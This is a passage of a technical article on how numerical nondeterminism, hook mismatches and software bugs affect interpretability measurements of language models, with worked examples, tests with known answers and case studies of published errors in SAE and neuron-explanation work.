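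The stricter settings cost very different amounts for different models. Bergson's developers timed 500 documents on an A100 GPU:

| Setting | Pythia-160M | OLMo-2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 31.2 s | 45.5 s |
| bfloat16, math attention | 31.0 s | 53.9 s |
| float32 with TF32 products, math attention | 27.5 s | 54.0 s |
| float32, math attention | 40.6 s | 141.2 s |

TF32 is an Nvidia mode that rounds the inputs of a float32 matrix product to fewer digits to speed it up. Compared with bfloat16 on OLMo-2-1B, full float32 takes about three times as long and the TF32 setting takes about a fifth longer. The developers say that not all models are affected, so it makes sense to run the diagnostic before switching to float32.

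The documentation attributes this to nondeterminism in the optimised attention backends. For gradients, this could mean that they depend on the batch, vary between identical runs, or both. Running the same document alone twice would distinguish between these. Cosine similarity also ignores length, so a gradient with the right direction but twice the correct length would still score 1.

### How small differences become different texts

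Greedy decoding always picks the most likely next token, so it should give the same text every time. Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B for 1,000 greedy answers to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" and got 80 different texts. The first 102 tokens were the same in all 1,000. At the next token, 992 continued with Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The batch size on a server depends on how many other requests arrive, and it affects rounding. The rounding therefore changed from one request to the next, which was enough to change the choice where two tokens were almost equally likely.

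*MarginGate* (2026) estimates how often changing the batch size changes a token in greedy decoding. It compared runs at several batch sizes and counted a changed token only if the texts had been identical up to that point, because after the first change the model is working on a different text. The rate was between 0.32% and 0.59% of tokens for two Llama models on three benchmarks. If changes were independent, a rate of 0.48%, measured for Llama 3.1 8B on maths problems, would leave only about 9% of 500-token answers unchanged.

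In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models with greedy decoding under 12 configurations, combining two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which writes long chains of reasoning, had the largest spread. Its accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest had a standard deviation across configurations of 9.15 percentage points in bfloat16, 5.74 in float16 and zero in float32. AIME has 30 problems, so 9.15 points is fewer than three problems. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the standard deviation in bfloat16 was 1.04 points, although over 90% of the answers diverged at some position, compared with 2.2% in float32.

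In one of their examples, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% under one configuration. Under another, "have" narrowly ranked first, with 46.65% to 46.64% for "know". The probability of "know" fell by about three percentage points, a large change for a quantity that many interpretability studies use as their metric.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the variation to the order in which parallel threads run. Thinking Machines Lab quotes this explanation and rejects it as incomplete. The experiment by Yuan and colleagues can't show which explanation is right, because they compared different configurations and did not report repeated runs of a single one. The results from the repeated matrix products and the exact emulator favour Thinking Machines Lab's explanation. The practical advice for someone reading activations is similar under both, but under Thinking Machines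 Lab's explanation a fixed batch shape on fixed hardware should give identical results.

### Batch-invariant kernels

A batch-invariant kernel adds the terms for each row in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab wrote such kernels for RMSNorm, matrix multiplication and attention. For matrix multiplication, it used a single kernel configuration for every shape. Attention was harder because long texts make it too slow to compute each sum on one core. A standard method divides the stored keys into as many equal parts as the GPU can use, so the boundaries move when the load changes. The batch-invariant version fixes the size of the parts. With 1,000 keys and a size of 256, it always makes three parts of 256 and one of 232. It also adds new keys and values to the KV cache before computing attention, so that prefill and token-by-token generation add terms in the same order.

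With these kernels, all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical. Matrix multiplication ran about 20% slower than in Nvidia's standard library. The time for 1,000 short requests to Qwen3-8B rose from 26 seconds to 55 seconds. With a better attention kernel it was 42 seconds, about 62% longer than the original time.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller slowdown with the method built into SGLang, a program for running language models at high speed. The slowdown averaged 34% with SGLang's two faster attention backends. LMSYS checked determinism with 50 trials per test, using the same prompt at different batch sizes, mixtures of long and short prompts, and prompts that shared a beginning. In normal mode one test gave 18 different outputs, while in deterministic mode every test gave one. At the time, deterministic mode did not support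 mixture-of-experts models and needed further changes for models split across more than two GPUs.

These kernels make a model consistent only across GPUs of the same type. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes this limit and describes ReproFuse, which is designed to give identical bits on different GPU types by restricting all arithmetic to one standardised operation. Yuan and colleagues' LayerCast instead stores weights in bfloat16 and converts them to float32 just before each multiplication. The order of addition can still change, but the rounding errors are so small that fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged. LayerCast used 34% less memory than full float32.

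A fixed batch shape or float32 is probably enough for most interpretability work, and either is easier to set up than batch-invariant kernels. Those kernels are more useful when a server must handle requests that vary in number and length. They make outputs repeatable but not more accurate, and they don't fix an incorrect attention mask.

### Activations from a serving engine

Researchers often generate text with a fast serving engine such as vLLM, then pass the text through a Hugging Face model to read its activations. The two programs use different kernels and sometimes different model code, so the activations are not exactly those that produced the text.

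*Difference in Log Probabilities Between vLLM and HF Model in Identical Environment* compares the two engines after a user's scores from a method for explaining model outputs changed with the engine. For OPT-125M in float16, the log-probabilities of 28 prompt tokens differed by 0.0015 on average and by at most 0.0065. In float32 the differences were almost negligible. Part of the float16 gap arose because the user's last step computed the Hugging Face log-probabilities in float16. Neighbouring float16 values are 0.0078 apart between 8 and 16, so rounding the result could by itself explain a gap of 0.0017 at −13.97, but not a gap of 0.0023 at −0.476, where the values are 0.00024 apart.

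The last step, converting logits to log-probabilities, matters more in bfloat16. In *Numerical Difference between vLLM logprobs and huggingface logprobs*, a user compared the two engines on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and found a median relative error of 2.8% in the log-probabilities. For one token, vLLM gave −0.668 and Hugging Face −0.602. When the user hooked vLLM's logits and applied the softmax separately, the result was again −0.602, which suggested that vLLM's own softmax was less stable. But vLLM's value may be the more accurate one. The user's code divided the bfloat16 logits by the temperature (0.7) in bfloat16, where values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so the division alone can shift a logit by up to 0.06. vLLM's value has more digits than bfloat16 can hold, so vLLM finished the calculation in a more precise format. The hooked calculation and Hugging Face may have agreed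 because they rounded the same way. Even with the hook, the median error was 1.3%, so some of the mismatch came from the model's forward pass.

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, made a larger comparison to see whether a checker can detect that a provider ran a model incorrectly. They generated about a million tokens per configuration and replayed the texts through a reference version in vLLM. In correct configurations, over 98% of tokens were the ones the reference would have chosen with the same random seed. Their score for the rest at temperature zero is

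$$\delta = \ell[\hat{t}] - \ell[t^*],$$

where $t^*$ is the token in the text, $\hat{t}$ is the token that the reference prefers, and $\ell$ gives the reference's logits. When the two tokens are the same, $\delta$ is zero. For sampled text, they add the same random noise to the logits that the engine used.

Karvonen and colleagues found that mixing GPU types and inference engines barely affected results for two 8-billion-parameter models. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, the Hugging Face version differed from vLLM about as much as a vLLM version that stored its keys and values in 8 bits. They judged this difference too large to count as noise and left the Hugging Face runs out of their main analysis. So, at least for this architecture, an explanation of text generated with vLLM can describe a measurably different model if it uses Hugging Face activations.

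The score is also useful in interpretability studies. Suppose someone wants to know why the model wrote "New York City" and analyzes one of the eight answers that contain it. In a Hugging Face replay, the model may well choose "Queens", as it did in most of the runs, and patching would then explain a choice that the replayed model doesn't make. Computing $\delta$ at every generated token finds these positions before the analysis starts. The study can report tokens with a small $\delta$ as near ties. A large $\delta$ suggests different weights, a different prompt template or a bug. This check is most important for text from an outside provider. Karvonen and colleagues cite an evaluation in which some providers of the Kimi K2 model reached only 61–72% similarity to a reference in how the model called tools.

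Small mismatches between two programs can also build up when the output of one feeds the other. Thinking Machines Lab trained a model by reinforcement learning, using one program to generate the answers and another to compute the updates. Without a correction for the mismatch, the reward collapsed partway through training. Training was smooth with the correction, and also when the two programs' results matched bit for bit.

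### Which measurements tolerate the noise

Averages over many examples tolerate numerical errors well, provided that the errors have no common direction. The clearest evidence is Yuan and colleagues' MATH500 result, in which accuracy varied by about one percentage point while nearly all the individual answers diverged. That result concerns accuracy, not activations, but the same reasoning applies to average activations and steering vectors. Averaging does not remove padding errors, because they shift many examples in the same direction.

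Linear probes should be almost as robust, although the evidence is indirect. A probe's answer changes only if the noise moves its score across the threshold. If scores are normally distributed around the threshold with a standard deviation of 1, and the noise is at most 0.01, answers can change only for the 0.8% of examples that score within 0.01 of the threshold. Accuracy should change by less than that, because some answers will go from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

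A single greedy continuation is poor evidence that a steering vector or ablation had an effect, because a change in batch size alone might also have changed the text. A control would rerun the unmodified model at several batch sizes and count how often its text changes.

Researchers use lists of top-activating examples to guess what an SAE feature means. These lists should be stable at the top and unstable near the cutoff, because only items close to the cutoff can move across it. Ong and colleagues found a related pattern with the same cause among the largest entries of a single activation vector, where the share of mismatches fell as the list got longer. A description based on the first few examples is therefore safer than a claim that a particular sentence is in the top 20.

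Numerical differences distort small patching effects the most, particularly when the baseline and patched runs have different batch shapes. A researcher studying GPT-2 small might run the clean prompt alone and then put 144 patched versions, one for each attention head, into a single batch. Every measured effect then includes any difference caused by the change in batch shape. It is better to put an unpatched copy in the batch and measure each effect against that row. Most matrix libraries give a row the same result wherever it sits in the batch, according to Thinking Machines Lab, so a patch that replaces a value with itself should have an effect of exactly zero. If it doesn't, a real effect has to be larger than that patch's effect to be distinguished from numerical noise. When the baseline and the patched run come from different engines, as in the float16 comparison of OPT-125M, a change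 of 0.005 in a log-probability could be noise.

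## Whether a hook reads and changes the tensor it names

A correct hook reads the quantity its name denotes, such as the attention output of layer 5, and a change made there affects the rest of the computation as the researcher intends. A parity test on logits alone checks neither property, because it never uses the hooks. A model's logits can therefore match the reference exactly while a hook returns the wrong value or changes a value that nothing later uses.

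### Before or after normalisation

Like the input to the MLP, "the input to attention" can mean the residual stream or its normalised copy, which has the same shape. Hugging Face's Llama code normalises the stream before it calls the attention module, so a hook on that module's input returns the normalised copy. In TransformerLens' compatibility mode, the older names for the inputs to attention and the MLP refer to the stream before normalisation.

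One reader of a steering tutorial for Llama tried to recompute the tutorial's attention activations by calling the attention module directly. The reader first passed in the cached keys, reshaped to 4,096 numbers per token, and then tried the token embeddings. Both inputs had the shape the module needs, but neither gave the tutorial's numbers. The embeddings were the right starting point for the first layer, and the reader got the same numbers after adding the input normalisation they had skipped.

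The choice also affects interventions. *Angular Steering* (2025) notes that researchers steer either raw or normalised activations. Suppose the root mean square of the entries is 20 for the stream and 5 for the steering vector. If the hook adds the vector to the stream, the vector is a quarter of the stream's size, and every later layer receives it. If the hook adds it to the normalised copy, whose root mean square is about 1, the vector is about five times as large as the activation, but only one block reads it. A steering strength is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper states whether the hook was before or after normalisation.

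The same question applies to a block's output in post-norm models such as OLMo 2. If the residual stream is (1, 2) and the attention module outputs (3, 4), a Llama-style model adds the two to get (4, 6). OLMo 2 first normalises the output, which gives (0.85, 1.13) if we ignore the learned scale, and then adds it to the stream to get (1.85, 3.13). Attention contributed the normalised vector to the stream, but a hook on the attention module returns (3, 4). An analysis that uses this hook to split a logit into contributions would use the wrong vector for every attention block.

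Input hook names are also less reliable in such models. According to TransformerLens, some compatibility names return the stream before normalisation in other models but the stream after attention in OLMo 2 and BERT-style models. A researcher who patches `hook_attn_in` in both Llama and OLMo 2 would therefore be running two different experiments.

The last entry in the list of hidden states from Transformers is often already normalised, which can affect probes. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to detect harmful requests and applied them to later versions of the same models. He confirmed in the source code that Qwen2 and Llama normalise only the last entry. This matters when a program searches all layers for the best probe, as his did. RMSNorm gives (3, 4) and (6, 8) the same result, so a probe on the last entry,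 unlike probes on the other entries, can't use the length of the vector.

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the search ran on eight different subsets of the prompts and chose a layer between 17 and 19 seven times and the last layer, layer 27, once. Tsatsos repeated the analysis with one fixed layer per model, and the result hardly changed. The main measure was AUC, the probability that the probe scores a random unsafe prompt above a random safe one. On reasoning models distilled from the base models, AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.010 with the search and by −0.013 to +0.011 with fixed layers. The exception therefore did not affect his conclusion, but an effect would have been harder to rule out if the search had often chosen the last layer.

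### Names that fit more than one value

Some errors come from the adapter, the code that maps a tool's names to the model's modules. If the adapter scales Gemma's embedding a second time when a hook reads it, the recorded value is 55 times too large for a model of width 3,072. The logits still match the reference because the model computes with the correct embedding, but comparing the recorded embedding with the first entry of the hidden states exposes the error.

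TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* gives one hook point two older names that refer to different quantities. It lists `attn.hook_out` both as the residual stream after attention, formerly `hook_resid_mid`, and as the attention output, formerly `hook_attn_out`. In the Llama-style example above, these are (4, 6) and (3, 4), so at least one entry is wrong. The hook probably returns the attention output, since it sits on the attention module. The page also lists the normalised vector and the scale under the same hook, although LayerNorm divides by one number per position and the listed shape has one number per entry of the stream. These may be mistakes in the documentation only, but a researcher who relies on either name should test which value it returns.

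A hook can also return the correct values in an unexpected shape. In GPT-2 small, 12 attention heads each produce 64 numbers per position. Compatibility mode reshapes them from one row of 768 into 12 rows of 64. Code that sets `z[:, :, 3]` to zero removes head 3 from the reshaped array. On the flat array, the same line zeroes only one number, which belongs to head 0. The ablation would have almost no effect, and the researcher might conclude that head 3 is unimportant.

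In DeepSeek's compressed attention, keys and values share a vector, so a patch to it can't change the keys without also changing the values. TransformerLens omits the usual hook names there, which is safer than keeping misleading ones because a missing name stops the program.

### The Transformers 4.54 change

A steering hook shows the effect of the change in Transformers 4.54, after which Llama and Qwen layers returned a tensor instead of a tuple. Suppose a batch has four prompts of 10 tokens each, in a model with a width of 4,096. A typical steering hook runs these two lines on the layer's output, where `v` is the steering vector:

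```
h = output[0]
h += v
```

Under the old return type, `h` has shape (4, 10, 4096), and the hook steers all four prompts. Under the new one, `output[0]` selects the first row of the array, so `h` has shape (10, 4096). The addition still works because `v` has 4,096 entries, but it steers only the first prompt. The other three go through the model unsteered, without an error message.

With a batch of one prompt, both versions steer that prompt, so a researcher who tries the hook on a single example before a large run gets the right answer. The error appears only in the large run, where it looks like a weak effect. If steering raises the rate of some behaviour from 10% to 50%, a batch of four gives an average of 20%, so the measured effect is 10 percentage points instead of 40. With a batch of 32, the measured effect falls to 1.25 points. The researcher could easily report that steering doesn't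 work on this model. Comparisons between models are also at risk, because whether a layer returns a tuple or a tensor depends on the architecture.

Whether the change causes an error message depends on how the hook is written:

| What the hook does with the four prompts | Layer returns a tuple | Layer returns a tensor |
|---|---|---|
| Adds `v` in place to `output[0]` | steers all four | steers the first |
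| Flattens `output[0]` into a list of token activations | 40 vectors | 10 vectors, all from the first prompt |
| Takes the last token with `output[0][:, -1, :]` | four vectors | error |
| Returns a tuple containing `output[0] + v` | steers all four | error in the next layer |

The flattening case would give an SAE a quarter of its intended training data, always from the first prompt in each batch. *fix(examples): te_llama compatibility with transformers >= 4.57* (sbhavani, 2026) repaired an NVIDIA example that failed with an error message because a custom Llama layer still returned a tuple. The fix refers to version 4.57 and later, whereas Dumas dates the change in the layers to 4.54. Researchers should check the return type in their installed version instead of relying on either number.

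A hook can handle both cases by testing whether the output is a tuple before it takes item 0. nnterp's `layers_output` does this for the user. But nnterp also leaves the original modules accessible, and code that uses `layers[5].output[0]` bypasses this check.

### Whether a change reaches the output

PyTorch runs a forward hook after a module computes its output. According to PyTorch's *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook*, a value that the hook returns replaces the output. If the hook returns nothing, the model uses the original tensor, so it is easy to write an intervention that has no effect. The line `output = output + v` creates a new tensor and names it `output` inside the hook, but the model never receives that tensor unless the hook returns it. The line `output += v` modifies the existing tensor in place, so it takes effect without a return statement.

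Some older code edits activations in place because PyTorch once raised an error when a forward hook returned a value. *Modify output forward hooks*, a post on PyTorch's forum, quotes source code that raised this error even though the documentation for version 1.1.0 allowed hooks to return values. If a hook saves `h` and then edits it in place with `h += v`, the saved activation also contains the steering vector, because both names refer to the same memory. Subtracting the saved "unsteered" activation from the steered one then gives exactly zero. Saving a copy of `h` avoids this.

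A forward hook runs after its module has finished, so editing the module's input there does not affect that module's computation, as an older version of the PyTorch documentation warns. The rest of the model may still use the edited tensor. In Hugging Face's Llama layer, the tensor that enters the first normalisation is also the one to which the layer later adds the attention output. If that tensor is (3, 4) and a forward hook on the normalisation adds (1, 0) to it in place, attention still works from (3, 4), but the layer adds the attention output to (4, 4). The edit does not affect that attention block but can affect everything after it. A pre-hook is the right tool for changing an input because it runs before the module.

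Attention weights are a common place for an edit to have no effect. With eager attention, the attention module in Transformers returns its weights along with its output. A forward hook can read and overwrite the returned weights, but the module has already used them to compute the output. Ablating them there therefore changes nothing, which a researcher could mistake for evidence that the attention pattern doesn't matter. nnterp instead hooks the weights in the middle of the computation, but its *Model Validation & Testing* warns that a model may transform them again before using them, and recommends printing the source code around the hook to see where it sits.

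An intervention can also fail because the hook never runs. PyTorch triggers hooks when code calls the module itself, so calling the module's `forward` method directly skips them. In TransformerLens, `hook_mlp_in` only fires if the user enables it with a separate setting. The library's verification suite tests whether hooks fire and gradients flow separately from whether the forward pass is accurate. When an adapter fails this test, the maintainers advise its author to look for an unregistered hook or an operation that replaced the tensor after the hook fired.

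Other hooks run too often. A hook stays attached until the user removes it with the handle that PyTorch returns. If a researcher runs a notebook cell twice and each run attaches a hook that adds $\alpha v$, the model receives $2\alpha v$. If the researcher then measures the baseline without removing the hooks, the baseline is steered too. During text generation, each new token has its own pass through the model, so the hook runs again. A hook meant to steer only the end of the prompt by adding a vector at the last position therefore also steers every token generated afterwards.

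The order of hooks matters when one records a value and another changes it. PyTorch runs global hooks, which apply to all modules, before hooks attached to a particular module. A global recording hook therefore stores a layer's output before a steering hook on that layer changes it.

Gradient-based methods use backward hooks to read gradients. Attribution patching, for example, uses gradients to estimate the effect of many patches at once. *PyTorch hooks Part 2* explains that PyTorch deprecated its original backward hooks because in many cases "they don't return the advertised quantity". For a module made of several operations, the input gradient could belong to the last operation instead of the whole module. Code that still uses the old hooks can therefore rank components by the wrong gradients even when all its activations are right.

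### What nnterp's loading checks catch

nnterp's four loading checks, which cover shapes, attention weights, interventions and layer skipping, catch only some of these errors. The shape check is the one that bears on the 4.54 change. nnterp expects a layer's output to have the shape (batch, position, width). Code that took item 0 of the new return value would get an array with no batch dimension, and the check would fail. But the check runs nnterp's own accessors, so it can't find the same mistake in a hook that the user wrote. It also passes whenever two quantities have the same shape. Raw and normalised streams do, as do the attention output and the stream after attention.

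The attention check would catch a hook on the wrong array if the values there don't sum to 1, but it still passes if the model modifies the weights after the hook. An earlier version of the nnterp documentation described eager attention as the default. Newer versions of nnterp run the check only when the user requests attention probabilities at load time, which also forces eager attention, so a successful load with the default settings gives no evidence about attention weights.

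Of the four checks, only the intervention check directly tests whether a change takes effect. It would catch an edit to a leftover copy of the attention weights, because the output would stay the same. It would not show that the change was the intended one, since adding a vector to the normalised copy or at the wrong layer also changes the output. The layer-skipping check tests a larger intervention on layer outputs, but it doesn't show whether a recorded attention output was taken before or after a post-norm.

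nnterp also warns users whose versions of NNsight and Transformers have no test results, and a user can then run the tests by hand. Loading without placing the model on a device skips some of the checks. The documentation says that a model that loads is "probably working correctly". That seems fair for names and shapes, but not for the meaning of a hook.

### Tests with a known answer

Stronger tests use cases in which the right result follows from the structure of the transformer. In a model that adds each block's output to the stream, the values at layer $l$ must satisfy

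$$x^{\text{after}}_l = x^{\text{before}}_l + a_l + m_l,$$

where $a_l$ and $m_l$ are the outputs of attention and the MLP. The researcher records all four and checks that the difference is no larger than the noise floor. In the OLMo 2 example, using the attention module's raw output gives (4, 6) after attention where the model has (1.85, 3.13), so the test fails. Adding up all the block outputs, the token embedding and any position embedding should likewise give the final stream before normalisation. That sum also exposes an embedding that the hook has scaled twice. BERT-style models need a different equation because they normalise after the addition.

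The sum doesn't test hooks on a block's input. To test those, the researcher can pass the recorded input back through the module and compare the result with the module's recorded output. The tutorial reader's failed attempts amounted to this test. If the two don't match, a tool described in Hugging Face's *Model debugging toolboxes* helps find the cause by logging a slice of every module's input and output during a forward pass.

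Patching a run with its own activations tests for errors as well as numerical noise. It catches tools that convert a value on reading but don't undo the conversion on writing. If the Gemma adapter above has this fault, writing the recorded embedding back makes it 55 times too large and the logits change. But a hook that never writes anything also passes the test.

Patching in the whole residual stream from another run tests whether a hook's write takes effect. For example, if "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is" have the same number of tokens, a researcher can replace the full stream after layer 10 in the France run, at every position, with the stream from the Italy run. Layer 11 and later layers then work from the Italy activations, so the logits must equal those of the Italy run. If they still equal the France logits, the write did not take effect. If they fall in between,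 the hook changed only part of the stream. This test works only if later layers receive nothing from the input except through the stream, so a model that feeds token information directly into later layers needs another test.

The test is most useful when it runs on several prompts with the same hook code as the experiment. With four copies of the France prompt and the in-place hook from the 4.54 example, adapted to overwrite the stream, only the first row changes to the Italy logits.

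| Error | nnterp's loading checks | Adding up block outputs | Patching a run with itself | Patching in another run's stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output read before a post-norm | missed | caught | missed | missed |
| Embedding scaled twice on reading and not restored on writing | missed | caught | caught | caught, at the embedding |
| User's hook changes only the first prompt | missed | missed | missed | caught |
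| Change never reaches the output | caught for nnterp's own hooks | missed | missed | caught |
| Stream read and written one layer too early | missed | caught if block outputs come from the right layer | missed | missed |

A hook that is consistently off by one layer still passes most of these tests, because each layer boundary is a valid place to read and write. Comparing the recorded residual stream with the list of hidden states from the Transformers library shows which layer the hook reads. For the last entry in that list, the researcher first has to apply the final normalisation to the recorded stream.

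Setting a block's output to zero through a hook should give the same logits as a fresh copy of the model with the block's output weights, and any output bias, set to zero. The two methods share no hook code, so agreement is good evidence that the ablation removed the right component. For steering hooks, a vector with random entries is a better test than a constant one. In a LayerNorm model, adding the same number to every entry of the stream has no effect on the predictions, so a correct hook would appear broken. Adding the random vector at one position should also leave the activations at all earlier positions unchanged in a model such as Llama or GPT-2, where tokens cannot attend to later ones.

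## Published results changed by errors in tools and analysis code

An interpretability result depends on several layers of software: the backend that does the arithmetic on a particular kind of chip, the model code that defines the network, the training code that fits an SAE or a probe, the code that implements the method under study, and the metric that summarises the outcome. Researchers have found errors in all of these layers, mostly in work that was already public. The consequences ranged from a model that produced gibberish after one edit to a good result that was explained incorrectly.

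### A backend that discarded weight updates

Simon (2025), in *the bug that taught me more about PyTorch*, describes an SAE whose training loss stopped falling far too early. She had reached much lower losses with the same architecture on similar data, so she blamed her settings and spent days varying them without success. The SAE was small enough to inspect directly, and she found that after a few training steps the decoder's weights had changed but the encoder's were exactly the same.

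Gradients were reaching the encoder, and an update with plain gradient descent changed its weights. Only Adam left them frozen. Adam keeps a running average $m$ of each weight's gradient and a running average $s$ of the squared gradient. Apart from a correction early in training, it changes the weight by

$$-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{s}+\epsilon},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. For the encoder, $m$ reached 196,000 while $s$ was exactly zero, which cannot happen when the gradients are nonzero. With $\eta = 0.001$ and $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$, the formula also gives an update of about 20 billion, yet the weights did not move at all.

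Simon next switched to float64, which also moved the computation to the CPU because PyTorch doesn't support float64 on Apple's GPUs. The encoder began to train. Under the usual float64 test, this would suggest rounding error, but the encoder also trained when she ran float32 on the CPU.

| Optimiser and setting | Does the encoder change? |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent, float32, Apple GPU | yes |
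| Adam, float32, Apple GPU | no |
| Adam, float64, CPU | yes |
| Adam, float32, CPU | yes |
| Adam, float32, Apple GPU, weights copied into standard memory order | yes |

The last row came from comparing every property of the encoder's and decoder's weight arrays. PyTorch normally stores a matrix row by row. When it transposes a matrix, it leaves the numbers in place and changes the rule for finding them, so the entries of each new row are no longer next to each other in memory. Simon's code had initialised the encoder as a copy of the transposed decoder, and the copy kept this scattered layout. Adam's running averages had the same layout. On Apple GPUs, two of the operations that Adam uses computed the right numbers for such arrays but wrote them to a temporary buffer and never copied them back. One operation should have updated $s$ and the other should have changed the weights. If only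 the first had failed, the weights would have exploded and the problem would have been obvious.

PyTorch fixed both operations in version 2.4. Simon reports that its random-number operations still had the same fault in PyTorch 2.10 on macOS versions before 15. No published conclusion changed, because she found the error during her project. She recognised the plateau as a problem because she remembered better runs. The decoder was still learning, so someone training an SAE on that data for the first time might have accepted the loss as the best achievable.

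### A different GELU in the model code

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to explain individual neurons of GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 wrote an explanation from text samples and the neuron's activations on them, then used the explanation to simulate the neuron's activations. The explanation's score measured how closely the simulated activations matched the real ones.

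OpenAI's code ran GPT-2 with an optimised version of GELU instead of the original, which introduced errors into the real neuron activations. For GPT-2 small, the activations were off by 0.0090 at the median, 0.0252 at the 90th percentile and 0.1736 at the 99.9th. The problem had no obvious symptom because GPT-2's behaviour barely changed. OpenAI disclosed it on 30 August 2023, nearly four months after the paper, in the project's README, which Ecosyste.ms' *Automated interpretability* reproduces. The team said it had recently discovered the problem but did not explain how.

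These errors are large for a change of GELU formula, since the exact formula and the tanh approximation, which caused the mismatch in Gemma, never differ by more than 0.0005 on the same input. OpenAI does not identify the optimised formula, so it may have been a coarser approximation, or small differences may have grown from layer to layer. If the differences grew, the errors could be larger in GPT-2 XL, the paper's main subject, which has 48 layers compared with 12 in GPT-2 small. A parity test would have easily exposed the error, because the median difference is 90 times the tolerance that TransformerLens' maintainers use for float32 logits.

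The README gives no corrected scores. Most explanations probably still hold, because a neuron's strongest activations are usually much larger than these errors. Scores for weakly active neurons are less certain, because they depend on how closely simulated values match recorded ones, and both may be only a few tenths.

### Dead features in the GPT-2 SAEs

Bloom (2024), in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, released 12 SAEs with about 25,000 features each. Many features of an SAE typically die during training: they stop activating on any input and no longer receive gradients. But in Bloom's SAEs, between 80% and 86% of features were alive in the first four layers, and almost all were alive in later ones. He credited this largely to ghost gradients, an extra loss term that trains dead features to fit the part of the activation that the SAE fails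 to reconstruct.

The results looked good, so the only possible sign of an error was that they were better than the code should have allowed. Within a day of the post, a reader pointed out an error in the ghost-gradient code. A dead feature has a negative pre-activation $z$, which the SAE's ReLU function turns into zero. Ghost gradients are supposed to replace ReLU with $e^z$ for these features, because $e^z$ has a nonzero slope everywhere. Bloom's code computed $e^{\mathrm{ReLU}(z)}$ instead.

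For $z = -2$, the correct version gives an activation of 0.135 with a slope of 0.135, so training can raise $z$ until the feature fires again. The faulty version gives $e^0 = 1$ with a slope of zero for every input on which the feature is off. The decoder direction still receives a gradient, but the encoder weights that determine whether the feature fires receive none.

Bloom then ran ablation experiments. The SAEs were still good, but he had halved the number of features at about the time he added ghost gradients, and a smaller SAE has fewer dead features anyway. He wrote that the smaller size had hidden the bug. A correct implementation reduced the number of dead features further.

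The SAEs were still sound, but Bloom's explanation for them was wrong, and so was his explanation for the shorter training time. Training had taken 20 hours for an SAE with 50,000 features on a billion tokens, and now took three hours for 25,000 features on 300 million tokens. If training time is proportional to both numbers, the smaller run should take 15% as long, which is exactly three hours. Like Simon, Bloom had changed two things at once and credited the wrong one. He credited ghost gradients with making the smaller run possible, but it worked while they were broken.

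### Two losses for the same SAE

The same release led to a disagreement over how well the SAEs worked. The standard check replaces the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measures the cross-entropy loss, the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the correct next token. Without an SAE, GPT-2 small has a loss of about 3.3. Bloom reported 3.33 with the layer 1 SAE in place and 3.45 with the layer 7 SAE. Sam Marks, who maintained a separate SAE codebase, got much higher losses when he tried to reproduce these results.

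| | Layer 1, Bloom | Layer 1, Marks | Layer 7, Bloom | Layer 7, Marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active features per token | 14.68 | 15 | 57.29 | 59.2 |
| Variance explained | 98.37% | 95% | 93.08% | 86% |
| Features alive | 83.4% | 46% | 100% | 96% |
| Loss with reconstruction | 3.33 | 6.45 | 3.45 | 4.38 |

A loss of 6.45 instead of 3.33 means that the model gives the correct token a probability about 23 times lower, on a geometric average. Marks thought the bug was equally likely to be in his code or in Bloom's.

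Marks and Bloom spent several comments ruling out explanations. Marks suspected that Bloom had included padding tokens, which are easy to predict and would lower the loss. Bloom suspected that Marks had used a different dataset or the wrong hook, since "layer 1" in Bloom's release means the stream entering the second block. Marks got the figures above when he repeated the test on Bloom's dataset, OpenWebText. He also confirmed that NNsight and TransformerLens gave him the same activations.

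Bloom then loaded one of Marks's SAEs into his code and got bad results, which improved when he added the SAE's decoder bias to the activations. The decoder bias is a learned vector that the SAE subtracts from its input, and Bloom concluded that Marks's code did not subtract it. Marks pointed to the line that performed the subtraction, and Bloom withdrew his explanation after trying his correction on all of Marks's residual-stream SAEs and finding that it helped only some of them.

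Logan Riggs, a third researcher, found the cause. He could reproduce Bloom's loss, but performance fell sharply after the 128th token. Bloom had trained and evaluated the SAEs on 128-token texts, while Marks had evaluated them on texts of any length. When Marks limited his texts to 128 tokens, he got Bloom's results.

The likely reason is that GPT-2 uses learned position vectors, and the one for position 500 never appeared in the SAE's training data, which covered only an eighth of GPT-2's 1,024 positions. Marks's SAE for Pythia-70M, which uses rotary embeddings instead, showed no such drop. But Marks had also trained on texts of varying length with padding on the left, which could also explain the difference, and nobody in the discussion tested the two explanations separately.

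Both loss figures were correct for the texts on which they were measured. Bloom's claim of good reconstruction therefore holds for short texts, but a researcher who used the SAEs on whole documents would have been studying a badly degraded model. The number of active features would not have revealed the problem, since it was nearly the same in both evaluations. The variance explained did fall, but 95% for layer 1 would seem good to anyone who had not also measured the loss.

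Some of the other gaps in the table have simpler causes. Marks had used only 8,192 tokens to check which features were alive. A feature that fires on one token in 10,000 has a 44% chance of not firing in that sample, so he would have counted many rare features as dead. Bloom had calculated variance explained by dividing the reconstruction error by the raw size of the activations, without subtracting their mean. If the squared error is 1 and the squared size of the activations is 40, or 10 after subtracting the mean, his formula gives 97.5% and the standard one gives 90%. When Bloom recalculated with the mean subtracted, he got very similar figures.

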